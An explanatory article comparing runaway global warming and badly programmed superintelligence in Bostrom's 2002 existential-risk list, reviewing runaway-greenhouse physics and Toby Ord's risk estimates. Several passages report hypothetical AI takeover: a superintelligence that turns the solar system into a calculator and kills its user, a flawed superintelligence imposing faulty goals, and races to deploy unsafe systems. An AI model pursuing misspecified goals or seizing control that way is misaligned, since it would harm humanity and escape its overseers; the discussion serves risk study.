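# Runaway global warming and AI in Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks

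## What Bostrom's 2002 paper says about runaway warming and superintelligence

An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002) and listed the ways such a disaster might happen. His list includes runaway global warming, in which warming feeds on itself, and badly programmed superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than humans whose makers give it the wrong goals. Both dangers have since become familiar public worries. Bostrom ranked eleven scenarios for the sudden extinction of intelligent life, with badly programmed superintelligence fourth and runaway global warming last.

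Bostrom was then in the philosophy department at Yale. He published the paper in volume 9 of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002, a year after its first version. It grew out of a talk to a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology. In his notice to that audience, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom mentions that he paid particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. The paper's origin may have influenced its ranking, in which nanotechnology is both first and sixth.

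### What counts as existential

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorts risks by scope, the size of the group in danger, and by intensity, how badly the disaster would affect each member. Scope can be personal, local or global. A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples them. Of the six resulting categories, existential risks are the one that is both global and terminal.

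| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Probability is a third dimension of risk. Other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is likely and if human action can greatly raise or lower that likelihood.

Most of what people mean by climate change is not an existential risk in Bostrom's classification. He listed "moderate global warming" as a global but endurable risk, along with threats to biodiversity and major worldwide recessions, and added that endurable does not mean acceptable. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would also be in this category, because humanity could eventually recover.

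Bostrom divided existential risks into four categories. A bang is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and longer lives. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until little or nothing of what we value remains.

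### The eleven bangs

Bostrom listed the bangs in this order:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo")
7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters, such as a particle accelerator experiment gone wrong
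9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom ordered the list roughly from most to least probable, in his own estimation. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm assertion, so the difference between fourth and fifth place probably means very little. The difference between superintelligence in fourth place and runaway warming in eleventh is harder to dismiss. He called the asteroid risk, which he ranked above runaway warming, "real but very small". By the figures he cited, a body at least 1 km across hits Earth about once in half a million years, or 1 in 5,000 for any given century, and he thought an extinction would probably take a bigger one. Taken at face value, the order implies that he considered runaway warming even less probable.

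Bostrom put runaway warming last on his list, but he left off other hazards altogether because they seemed too unlikely to wipe out humanity. These included supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts, loss of biodiversity and the build-up of air pollution.

### The two entries side by side

The entry on runaway warming is three sentences long and cites no source. Bostrom supposed that the release of greenhouse gases might turn out to be a strongly self-reinforcing process, in which warming causes further warming. He suggested that "maybe" this happened on Venus, which now has a dense carbon dioxide atmosphere and a temperature of about 450 °C. He hoped that people would have the technology to counteract the trend before it became truly dangerous.

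Bostrom's entry on runaway warming contains no physics beyond the comparison with Venus. He did not ask whether Earth could follow the same path, how much carbon dioxide that would take, or how long it would last. His only reassurance was the hoped-for remedy. He gave more support in his entry on accelerator accidents, which he listed eighth. He reported that the feared outcomes seem impossible on the best current theories, and added the observation that cosmic rays already collide in nature at energy densities far above anything in a laboratory. Someone who read only the warming entry could not tell whether Bostrom put it last because the physics forbids runaway warming, because engineers would probably fix it, or because he found it hard to believe.

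The superintelligence entry is only slightly longer, but it explains how the disaster could happen. The makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to wipe out humanity, if its far greater intelligence makes it powerful enough to do so. In Bostrom's example, they mistakenly make a subgoal the supreme goal. Someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem. To get more computing power, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked, though no one intended any harm. For details, Bostrom referred readers to *Friendly AI*, a 2001 work by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

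In the superintelligence entry, Bostrom explained how such a disaster could happen, but not how likely it is. His account depends heavily on the machine having the power to cause one, an assumption he did not defend there. So he gave little argument for where he ranked either risk. The two entries differ on the chance to correct a mistake. Bostrom's first general point about existential risks was that trial and error cannot work against them, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. His hope for a climate remedy assumes that people will see the trend and have time to act on it. The superintelligence entry is about the first such machine, and he mentioned no similar period for acting. This could be why he ranked the two so far apart, but he did not say so.

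### Where the categories leave climate and AI

Bostrom's classification counts runaway warming as a bang, but moderate warming is endurable and so not an existential risk. Environmental damage also appears among the crunches, under "resource depletion or ecological destruction". There Bostrom had in mind a civilisation that loses its technology in some other cataclysm and cannot recover it, perhaps because the easily mined coal, oil and minerals are gone. He judged crunches as a group much less probable than bangs.

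Warming could be far worse than moderate, bad enough to bring down governments and harvests across much of the world, and still be nothing like Venus. It would count as existential only if it led to extinction or to a collapse from which humanity never recovered. Bostrom gave that case no entry of its own, so the eleventh place he gave runaway warming applies only to one extreme scenario and does not rank climate change as a whole.

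Superintelligence's fourth place among the bangs understates how much of the concern in the paper is about AI, because AI also appears among the shrieks, which Bostrom thought had substantial probability. He listed "flawed superintelligence" again there, for the case where the machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals without this amounting to a bang. Another shriek is a repressive world regime, which a small group could set up if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. In a footnote, however, Bostrom called the chance of one popular scenario, extermination in a conventional war against roughly human-level robots, extremely small.

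### How an impossible event can be a risk

Bostrom's probabilities are all subjective, meaning they measure how likely something is given what people know at the time. An event such as runaway warming could therefore have been a genuine risk even if it is physically impossible.

Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb. Some of the scientists who built it worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction. Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives more detail. The physicist Edward Teller thought of the possibility in 1942, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations. These indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first test in 1945 confirmed it. We now know that ignition was never possible, but nobody could be sure beforehand. Because decisions have to rest on what people know at the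 time, Bostrom counted the test as the first human-made existential risk.

The calculation about the atmosphere could also have been wrong. In 1954 American scientists predicted that Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear device, would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Bostrom thought it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not the atmospheric one.

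Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a paper of 2013, turned the worry into a rule about probabilities, which he drew from work by the philosopher Toby Ord with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose an analysis finds that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The probability to act on then has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(analysis sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(analysis flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

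In an example with invented numbers, the estimated chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis behind this estimate is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred. The risk from a flawed analysis is then one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original estimate, so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the experts have made a mistake.

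This means that even a good scientific argument against runaway warming lowers the subjective probability without taking it to zero. How low it goes depends on how well tested the argument is. The probability can also change as climate scientists learn more, even though the planet's physics stays the same, so an estimate from 2002 has no special authority after further research.

### The overall estimate, and superintelligence as a remedy

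Bostrom gave no probability for either runaway warming or superintelligence. He estimated only the total risk from all existential disasters. He thought it would be misguided to put that risk below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher, but he gave no time frame. He called the figure his subjective opinion and based it partly on the specific dangers and partly on indirect considerations, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which might mean that most civilisations destroy themselves. He didn't reach it by adding up estimates for each danger, so it can't be used to calculate a share for warming or superintelligence. He also said that a total risk of about 1% would be enough to justify very serious attention.

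Bostrom also saw superintelligence as a protection against other dangers. He argued for differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones to try to get them in a safe order. He wanted superintelligence early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that once it existed it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which the world had destructive nanotechnology and no defence against it. Getting nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

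Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence early works only if that superintelligence is not the badly programmed one in his fourth entry. It also assumes that haste does not make bad programming more likely, a possibility he did not discuss when he argued for speed. He made no similar argument for hastening global warming to reduce another risk. A superintelligence might supply the technical remedy for warming that he hoped for in the eleventh entry, though he did not make that connection.

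### Climate in the papers of 2013 and 2019

In 2013 Bostrom replaced the four categories with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation (humanity reaches mature technology but in a way that wastes most of its value) and subsequent ruination. The first three correspond roughly to bangs, crunches and shrieks. He reported that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk at 10–20% for the century, and warned that such figures depend heavily on judgement.

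Climate has a small part in Bostrom's 2002 paper. He used a warming of 0.01 °C as an example of a harm that is global but imperceptible, and he cited managing the climate as a problem that may require agreement among most industrialised and industrialising countries. Superintelligence comes first in a list of "far more important risk areas", which does not include climate. He feared that researchers would neglect these areas in favour of minor risks that suit their existing methods. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre he directed, similarly wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that there "appear to be" significant existential risks in machine superintelligence, while there "might also be" some in climate change. The same page describes researchers studying climate risk with simulations and future technologies with theoretical modelling, so the two differ in the kind of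 evidence available. Bostrom's answer to this difference was that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible.

By 2019, Bostrom was using extreme warming as a thought experiment. He asked whether some future invention might devastate civilisation by default unless the world greatly strengthened its policing and global governance. He set the threshold for devastation below extinction, using examples such as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He called one scenario that could reach this threshold "worse global warming". Typical forecasts without serious cuts in emissions were for 3 to 4.5 °C of warming by 2100. Bostrom imagined that the climate responded several times more strongly to carbon dioxide, causing 15 or 20 °C of warming, or that greenhouse gases built up for years with little visible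 effect before temperatures shot up.

Bostrom presented all this as a departure from the actual world. In a note, he gave a reason why such a sensitive climate is a remote possibility. The air held about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago, compared with about 410 when he wrote. If the climate were that sensitive, such levels would presumably have disrupted the evolution of complex life, and human civilisation could probably never have arisen. The 2002 entry had no such argument from the Earth's history. This argument counts against an extremely sensitive climate but does not by itself settle whether a runaway is possible. Bostrom also kept his earlier hope of a technical fix, writing that to make warming a truly civilisational threat, one may also have to suppose that geoengineering, deliberate intervention to cool the planet, does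 not work.

Bostrom was interested in the structure of runaway warming, in which many people each gain a little from an action that does a little damage, and the damage adds up. He placed the race to build superintelligence under a different heading, where a few powerful actors face strong incentives to do something disastrous. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Bostrom thought both problems called for stronger global governance, but individual lapses matter less with warming. Dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, so a government can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it matters little if a few escape punishment.

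## Whether greenhouse gases could make Earth run away

Climate and planetary scientists have studied whether physics allows a runaway on Earth, a question Bostrom left open. They calculate that burning all the world's coal, oil and gas would not turn Earth into Venus, though they disagree about how large the safety margin is. They find it harder to rule out a lesser catastrophe, in which the climate is stable but about 40 °C hotter than today's.

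### Why strong feedback is not enough

The self-reinforcing warming that Bostrom described already happens on Earth. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, so the air warms again. The former NASA climate scientist James Hansen (2013), in *Making Things Clearer*, uses a simple sum to show why this need not run away. Suppose something warms the planet by 1 °C and feedback adds half of any warming again. The extra half degree brings a further quarter, then an eighth, and the total settles at twice the original warming:

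1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

If each round of warming causes further warming f times as large, the total is 1/(1 − f) times the original warming, which is finite as long as f stays below 1. Hansen's example uses a feedback of one half, and he puts the water vapour feedback a little below that. All the fast feedbacks together multiply warming by two to three. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.2 °C on its own, and by 2.4 to 3.6 °C with these feedbacks.

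A warmer planet normally radiates more heat to space, which keeps f below 1. The planet warms only until the heat going out matches the sunlight it absorbs. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain how a hot, wet atmosphere can stop the outgoing heat from rising as the planet warms.

Water vapour absorbs most of the heat that the surface gives off. The heat that escapes to space comes from a layer high in the atmosphere, with little vapour above it, and the amount depends on that layer's temperature. Today, the layer warms when the surface does. In an atmosphere made mostly of steam, it no longer does, because the temperature at each pressure is the one at which water condenses. Heating the surface then evaporates more of the ocean and adds gas at the bottom of the atmosphere, but the layer that radiates to space doesn't change. The planet's heat loss therefore stops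 rising at a maximum called the radiation limit.

A planet that absorbs more sunlight than this limit keeps heating until its surface reaches about 1,400 K (1,100 °C). The surface then glows at shorter wavelengths, which water vapour lets through, and the temperature stabilises again. The ocean has evaporated long before then. The weight of the steam keeps raising the pressure and with it the boiling point, so the water doesn't boil as it would in an open pot, and some stays liquid until 374 °C.

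### How close Earth is to the limit

Averaged over its surface, Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre (W/m²). Goldblatt and Watson put the radiation limit near 300. Carbon dioxide does not close this gap directly. It makes the surface hotter, but once the planet has settled it still sends out the same 240 W/m² that it takes in. To reach the limit, Earth would have to absorb more sunlight, which means reflecting less of the roughly 340 W/m² that arrives. It now reflects 30%. To absorb 285 W/m², the lowest value they took for the limit, it would have to reflect only 16%:

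340 × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 240

340 × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 285

The difference is 45 W/m², which would be hard to make up. Turning all the land into darker ocean would add 5 W/m², and removing every low cloud would add about 25 W/m². Goldblatt and Watson concluded that adding carbon dioxide was unlikely to trigger a full runaway "even in principle". But they were not comfortable with this answer, because nobody understood how clouds and humidity would behave in such heat, and the detailed calculations of the limit were more than twenty years old.

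In 2013 Goldblatt redid the calculations with Tyler Robinson, Kevin Zahnle and David Crisp, using newer data on how water vapour absorbs radiation. They published the results in *Nature Geoscience* as *Low Simulated Radiation Limit for Runaway Greenhouse Climates*. The new limit was lower, at 282 W/m², and a steam atmosphere would absorb more sunlight than previously calculated, at 294 W/m². So a steam atmosphere, once formed, could keep itself hot under today's sunlight. When the journalist Robert Kunzig asked him about the 2012 conclusion for *Will Earth's Ocean Boil Away?* (2013), Goldblatt replied, "I was plain wrong then." He added that a runaway being possible in theory does not mean it will happen.

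Dry air and clouds protect Earth at present. Much of the air is far from saturated, especially in the dry belts on either side of the tropics, so heat escapes easily through it. Clouds reflect more energy than they trap. The 2013 calculation left out clouds, which partly explains why its figure for absorbed sunlight was so far above the actual 240 W/m².

Carbon dioxide matters on the new figures because it can help push the planet towards the steamy state, and the more of it there is, the less extra heating the present climate can take before it tips. Goldblatt and his co-authors calculated this margin for several concentrations, in parts per million (ppm):

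| Carbon dioxide | Margin before runaway | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial (about 280 ppm) | 24 W/m² | Today's level is about 430 ppm |
| 936 ppm | 18 W/m² | A little over twice today's level |
| 3,000 ppm | 8 W/m² | Roughly what burning all fossil fuels would give, by Goldblatt's estimate |
| 30,000 ppm | None | Ten times that |

Although 3,000 ppm is only a tenth of the runaway threshold, reaching it would use up two-thirds of the margin in watts. The amount of fossil fuel in the ground is also uncertain. In *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2012) count tar sands, oil shale and gas that new techniques might extract, and estimate that CO2 could conceivably reach 16 times its 1950 level, or about 5,000 ppm. That is still only a sixth of the runaway threshold, and it assumes that people keep burning all the fossil fuel they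 can find for centuries.

### What clouds do to the answer

Leaving out clouds is a serious gap, since they could shift the result in either direction. Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, used a three-dimensional climate model that simulates clouds and winds. They started with a planet like Earth and increased the sunlight in steps. With continents and 376 ppm of carbon dioxide, the runaway began at 375 W/m² of incoming sunlight, about 10% more than Earth receives. Without carbon dioxide, it began at 400 W/m². The gas therefore lowers the threshold, but they tested no concentration above 376 ppm, so their work can't confirm or replace the figure of 30,000 ppm.

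Once the simulated ocean began to evaporate substantially, the clouds thickened and rose. In a version of the planet covered by ocean and without carbon dioxide, reflectivity increased from 0.2 to 0.45. This had a cooling effect, but the extra water vapour trapped more heat than the clouds reflected. The process was slow to start, with the first 80 °C of warming taking more than a century and evaporating well under 1% of the water in an Earth-sized ocean.

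In October 2026, Bhatnagar, Bolmont and colleagues, in *Gen-EBM*, used a much simpler model, which tracks only temperature by latitude, to study which climates are possible at Earth's distance from the Sun. They found three stable ones: a frozen planet at −70 °C, a temperate one at 15 °C and a post-runaway one at 615 °C. This fits Goldblatt's revised view that a steam-covered Earth could persist under today's sunlight. But the model fixes the reflectivity of an ice-free planet at about 0.28, so it leaves out the cloud brightening that Chaverot and colleagues saw. It also doesn't vary carbon dioxide. Knowing that a hot state exists doesn't help much in judging how hard it would be to reach.

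### The moist greenhouse

A planet can become lethally hot without reaching any radiation limit. In a moist greenhouse, the climate is stable but tens of degrees hotter than today's, and water vapour makes up a large share of the lower atmosphere. Today, a cold layer at the top of the lower atmosphere freezes water out before it rises higher. As the surface warms, this layer moves up into thinner air and removes water less effectively. According to Goldblatt and Watson, raising the average surface temperature from 17 to 57 °C would put 21 times as much water into the stratosphere. That water could destroy the ozone layer, and its hydrogen would slowly escape into space.

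Enough warming would produce a moist greenhouse, so greenhouse gases could certainly cause one. The concentration required depends heavily on the model. A 1986 calculation that kept clouds fixed put the threshold at over 10,000 ppm of CO2, above even the high estimate for fossil fuels. The model in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing* (Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke, 2016) reached a moist greenhouse at 1,520 ppm.

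At 770 ppm of carbon dioxide, the planet that Popp and colleagues simulated behaved much like Earth and was about 4.6 °C warmer than at 354 ppm. At 1,520 ppm it left that state and settled above 57 °C. Clouds caused the jump. As the planet warmed, its large-scale winds weakened, and tall storm clouds spread into tropical regions that had been dry and clear. The high, cold tops of these clouds trap heat well. The clouds became thick and bright enough to halt the warming only at far higher temperatures. When the team then cut carbon dioxide back to 770 ppm, the planet stayed hot.

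The figure of 1,520 ppm does not apply to present-day Earth, though fossil fuels could supply that much. The simulated planet was all ocean, with no land, sea ice or seasons, and it began about 6 °C warmer than Earth. Popp and colleagues say that the real Earth would certainly need stronger forcing to become unstable. Another version of the same model, set up for Earth, became unstable somewhere between 4,480 and 8,960 ppm.

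They reconcile the two results by noting that starting 6 °C warmer has about the same effect as two doublings of carbon dioxide, a factor of four. The jump on the ocean planet came between 770 and 1,520 ppm, so the same conversion would put Earth's threshold at roughly 3,000 to 6,000 ppm. That range overlaps with estimates of what burning all fossil fuels could produce. The calculation is rough and rests on one family of models, but it means that a moist greenhouse is much closer than a full runaway to the limit of what humans could cause.

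Other models differ on whether such a state exists. Chaverot and colleagues found no stable state between a temperate climate and a full runaway. They report that the usual explanation for this difference is the amount of moisture each model puts in the stratosphere, which affects how much heat escapes. Settling the question would require more detailed simulations of clouds.

### How Hansen changed his mind

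Hansen gave the best-known warning of a runaway in his 2009 book *Storms of My Grandchildren*. He wrote that burning all the oil, gas and coal would bring a "substantial chance" of starting one. If people also burned the tar sands and oil shale, he believed "the Venus syndrome is a dead certainty". Goldblatt and Watson wrote their review partly to test this claim, and thought the danger he had in mind was, in physical terms, a moist greenhouse.

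Hansen largely changed his mind. In a paper the Royal Society published in 2013, he, Sato and others simulated repeated doublings of carbon dioxide and found that no plausible human-made increase in greenhouse gases would cause a full runaway. Before Earth could become like Venus, with its carbon baked out of the rocks, it would have to lose its ocean to space, which they calculated would take 100 million to a billion years. But natural weathering of rocks would remove the extra carbon dioxide within 10,000 to 100,000 years. In his own statement in April 2013, Hansen said that at least one sentence of the book needed correcting, because the tropical ocean would not boil.

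Hansen kept a milder version of the warning. In the simulations, 8 to 16 times the 1950 level of carbon dioxide produced 16 to 24 °C of global warming. That would melt all the ice and might release carbon from thawing methane deposits and burning peat. He calls such a release a "mini-runaway", in which feedback is too strong for the sum above to settle, but stops when the carbon runs out.

People would have trouble keeping cool long before Earth became as hot as Venus. A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat, which in hot weather it must lose mostly by sweating. It cannot lose enough heat when the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce, stays above 35 °C. Hansen and colleagues estimate that warming of 10 to 12 °C would expose much of today's population to such conditions. On this basis Hansen wrote that burning all fossil fuels could leave the planet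 "human-free". This goes further than his calculations, because he and his colleagues also write that people could still work outdoors in the mountains in summer even with 25 °C of warming. Goldblatt told Kunzig that burning all fossil fuels would not sterilise the planet but might topple Western civilisation.

### The evidence from Earth's past and from Venus

About 50 million years ago, in the Eocene, Earth was 10 to 12 °C warmer than now, with carbon dioxide at around 1,000 ppm. About six million years earlier, a burst of carbon had raised temperatures by 5 or 6 °C within a few thousand years. The ocean did not boil away, and life survived. The planetary scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert told Kunzig that if Earth were going to run away, it would probably have done so then.

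A runaway would have sterilised Earth, so scientists examining their own planet's history would find no runaway there, however probable one had been. This weakens the argument that our survival shows a runaway is unlikely. It has less effect on the evidence from measurements, which still show how the climate responded at about 1,000 ppm under a Sun nearly as bright as today's, but are little guide to its response at 3,000 or 5,000 ppm.

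Bostrom's 2019 argument from the Cambrian, when the air held about 4,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, does less to fill that gap than it seems to, because the Sun was dimmer then. Hansen and colleagues treat a doubling of carbon dioxide as equal to 2% more sunlight, and put the Sun about 6% dimmer 600 million years ago. If it was 5% dimmer in the Cambrian, the dimming would have offset two and a half doublings, and 4,000 ppm then would have made the planet about as warm as 700 ppm would now.

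Venus, the only example Bostrom gave, is a doubtful precedent. In the usual account, it once had an ocean but absorbed so much sunlight that its greenhouse effect ran away and it lost its water to space. Venus receives nearly twice as much sunlight as Earth. Its remaining water is about a hundred times richer in heavy hydrogen than Earth's, as expected if the lighter kind escaped. This is good evidence that Venus lost water, but not that the water was ever liquid. In 2021 Martin Turbet and colleagues simulated a young Venus that began with its water as steam, and found that clouds on the night side would have kept it too hot for an ocean to form. Chaverot and colleagues therefore treat the loss of an early ocean as one scenario among others.

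*The punctuated evolution of the Venusian atmosphere*, a 2025 paper, models something closer to Bostrom's picture, in which gases cause the damage. In the model, upheavals in Venus's interior release volcanic gas in bursts, and two or three of them can be enough to make liquid water unstable at the surface. This is not a true runaway, in which a planet absorbs more energy from sunlight than it can radiate away, and Venus is much nearer the Sun than Earth is.

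### Whether technology could stop it

Goldblatt and Watson considered how the technical fix that Bostrom hoped for might work. Earth would be absorbing too much sunlight, so the fix would have to block or reflect some of it permanently. Reflective particles in the stratosphere might help in an emergency, but they fall out too soon to be a permanent fix. A more robust scheme would place millions of small sunshades between Earth and the Sun to block 1.8% of sunlight, or about 6 W/m². Each sunshade would last only a few decades, so people would have to keep replacing them.

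The sunshades' 6 W/m² would be useful for preventing a runaway. By Goldblatt's 2013 figures, raising carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level to 3,000 ppm uses up 16 W/m² of the margin, and the sunshades would restore over a third of that. They look much less useful once runaway warming has begun. Chaverot and colleagues simulated dimming the Sun over an ocean planet without carbon dioxide that had already reached 96 °C. Cutting sunlight from 400 to 375 W/m² did not stop the warming. Cutting it to 350 restored the temperate climate, but that is a 12.5% reduction, seven times what the sunshades offer. It is encouraging that Earth's 340 W/m² is already below the level at which their planet recovered, but an Earth undergoing runaway warming, unlike theirs, would have a great deal of carbon dioxide in its air.

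The other option is to remove the carbon, and Hansen estimated what that would cost in a mini-runaway. If warming set off a natural release of 5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, people could in principle capture it as fast as it came out. At the American Physical Society's estimate of $2 trillion per billion tonnes, this would cost about $10 trillion a year. Hansen thought better technology might reduce that by a factor of a few at most.

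Hansen expects the most extreme warming to take several centuries, which supports Bostrom's hope. However, the danger may be hard to detect in advance. Goldblatt and Watson suggest that a climate nearing the limit might respond more and more strongly to each addition of carbon dioxide, which could serve as a warning. But some models jump abruptly from one state to another, and the two researchers concluded that it isn't obvious what warning signs to look for.

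## Ord's estimates of one in a thousand for climate and one in ten for AI

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how likely each kind of risk was to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, whereas Bostrom had only ranked them. Ord discussed his estimates in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

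| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 |
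| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up more than half of Ord's total, and climate change less than 1%. Even so, Ord thought climate change a thousand times more dangerous than asteroids and comets, which Bostrom had placed above runaway warming. They differ partly because Bostrom ranked only runaway warming, while Ord's figure covers every way climate change could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, including a collapse of civilisation with no recovery.

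Ord also dates a catastrophe from the moment it becomes unavoidable. For an asteroid, that is the last day on which a deflection mission could have worked. For climate change, it is the point of no return, so a collapse centuries from now still counts if that point is passed within his hundred years. In *Runaway Climate*, Hansen (2026) now uses the title phrase in a similar sense, for a climate pushed past the point of no return, and keeps "Venus syndrome" for warming that boils the ocean.

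### What kind of numbers these are

These estimates are Ord's own judgements, not the output of a model. He listed them in one table and separately reported figures from scientists where they existed, such as the chance of an asteroid more than 10 km across hitting Earth. He told Wiblin and colleagues that readers need not accept his number for a risk on the strength of the few pages he wrote about it. He gave numbers because a phrase like "serious risk" could mean one in a million or one in ten, and because he wanted others to be able to correct him. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are not "completely objective" and are meant only to show the right order of magnitude.

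The estimates allow for people responding to the dangers. Ord guessed that the total risk would be about 1 in 3 if the world carried on mostly ignoring them. He halved it because he expected near misses to alarm people into action, above all on AI and engineered pandemics. So his 1 in 10 for AI is the risk he thought would remain after a substantial effort to make it safe.

### How Ord arrived at the climate figure

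Ord began his research expecting to show that climate change could be terrible without posing much existential risk. He wanted to start by telling readers not to worry about Earth becoming like Venus. In the interview he cited "a good Nature paper" according to which no amount of carbon dioxide could cause a runaway unless the Sun brightened or Earth moved closer to it.

Ord did not name the paper. His description resembles Goldblatt and Watson's 2012 conclusion but does not fit Goldblatt's revised 2013 figures, under which 30,000 ppm would be enough. Ord's summary is therefore too strong as a statement about any amount of the gas, though it still fits the amounts fossil fuels could supply.

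This probably made little difference to his estimate, because he didn't think a single paper could settle the matter. He was more careful in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, where he said that very good papers argue against a runaway on Earth, but that the question is not conclusively settled.

Ord was more worried about a moist greenhouse effect, which might warm Earth by 40 °C, than about a runaway one. Scientists had reassured him about the runaway effect and then mentioned the moist greenhouse as a separate matter, but he thought the two would be much the same for anyone living through them. He expected neither to happen, but he couldn't rule out either with much confidence.

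Wiblin objected that Earth has been much hotter before and kept its oceans. Ord had hoped to use that argument himself and still found it somewhat reassuring, but he gave it up as a proof because records of the distant past are unreliable and the continents were sometimes arranged differently. The speed of warming may also matter, as well as the temperature reached. Today's warming could be the fastest ever, but the temperatures in the records are mostly thousands of years apart, so a short spike would not show up.

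Ord then looked for feedbacks that could release much more carbon. He focused on two stores, permafrost (permanently frozen ground) and methane clathrates (an ice-like substance on the ocean floor that traps methane). Each contains more carbon than people have emitted so far, and more than all living things contain. Scientists think that most of it will stay where it is or escape over many centuries. Ord accepted this but found no firm upper limit on how much could escape. For a sense of scale, he used studies of burning all known fossil fuel reserves, which hold about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly as much as the clathrates. The studies suggested 9 to 13 °C of warming.

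Even the ordinary forecasts were less certain than he had expected. In 2020 the standard range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and scientists gave only a two-thirds chance that the true value lay inside it. If people add enough carbon dioxide for somewhere between one and two doublings, the range of warming is far wider:

1 doubling × 1.5 °C = 1.5 °C

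2 doublings × 4.5 °C = 9 °C

Ord added that when politicians speak of keeping warming below 3 °C, they usually mean the middle estimate. The same policy could bring 5 °C if the climate turns out to be more sensitive.

### Whether such warming would end civilisation

With 10 °C of warming, parts of the world would become too hot for people to live outdoors. Ord looked at models up to about 20 °C and found substantial habitable areas, particularly along coasts and on high plateaus such as Tibet. Most people might die, but Ord said that if astronomers found a planet with a third of Earth's land, nobody would conclude that it could never support a civilisation.

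Wiblin wasn't sure that a world with fewer people could keep its technology. If the remaining land could feed only a billion people, there might be too few researchers and factories to make advanced microprocessors, for example, and progress might stop for good. Ord replied that the world was already considerably developed by the time it had a billion people, and survivors would also have today's knowledge. He agreed that some populations would be too small, since ten people could not run a space programme. Koehler pointed out that a permanently poorer Earth might still lose much of its potential, such as the chance to settle other planets. Ord doubted that the loss would be large, but accepted that halving humanity's prospects would be half as bad as an existential catastrophe. His case seems to have a gap here, because people might be able to live on a much hotter Earth without being able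 to rebuild everything on it.

Ord found no mechanism by which climate change would end humanity, but he still put the risk at 1 in 1,000, mostly to account for mechanisms nobody has thought of. His precedent was nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the Sun. Nuclear weapons had existed since 1945, but scientists identified this danger only in 1982 and 1983, partly because exploring other planets had made them think about dust storms on Mars. Ord thought it was reasonable for people in the 1950s to worry that nuclear war might end humanity, even without knowing how it would happen.

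The analogy supports a small probability better than a large one. Ord said that few people were looking for such mechanisms before the 1980s, whereas many scientists now study the effects of warming. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, he also said that there was no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction. Nuclear winter therefore shows that researchers can overlook a global disaster for decades, but not that they would overlook one that could cause extinction.

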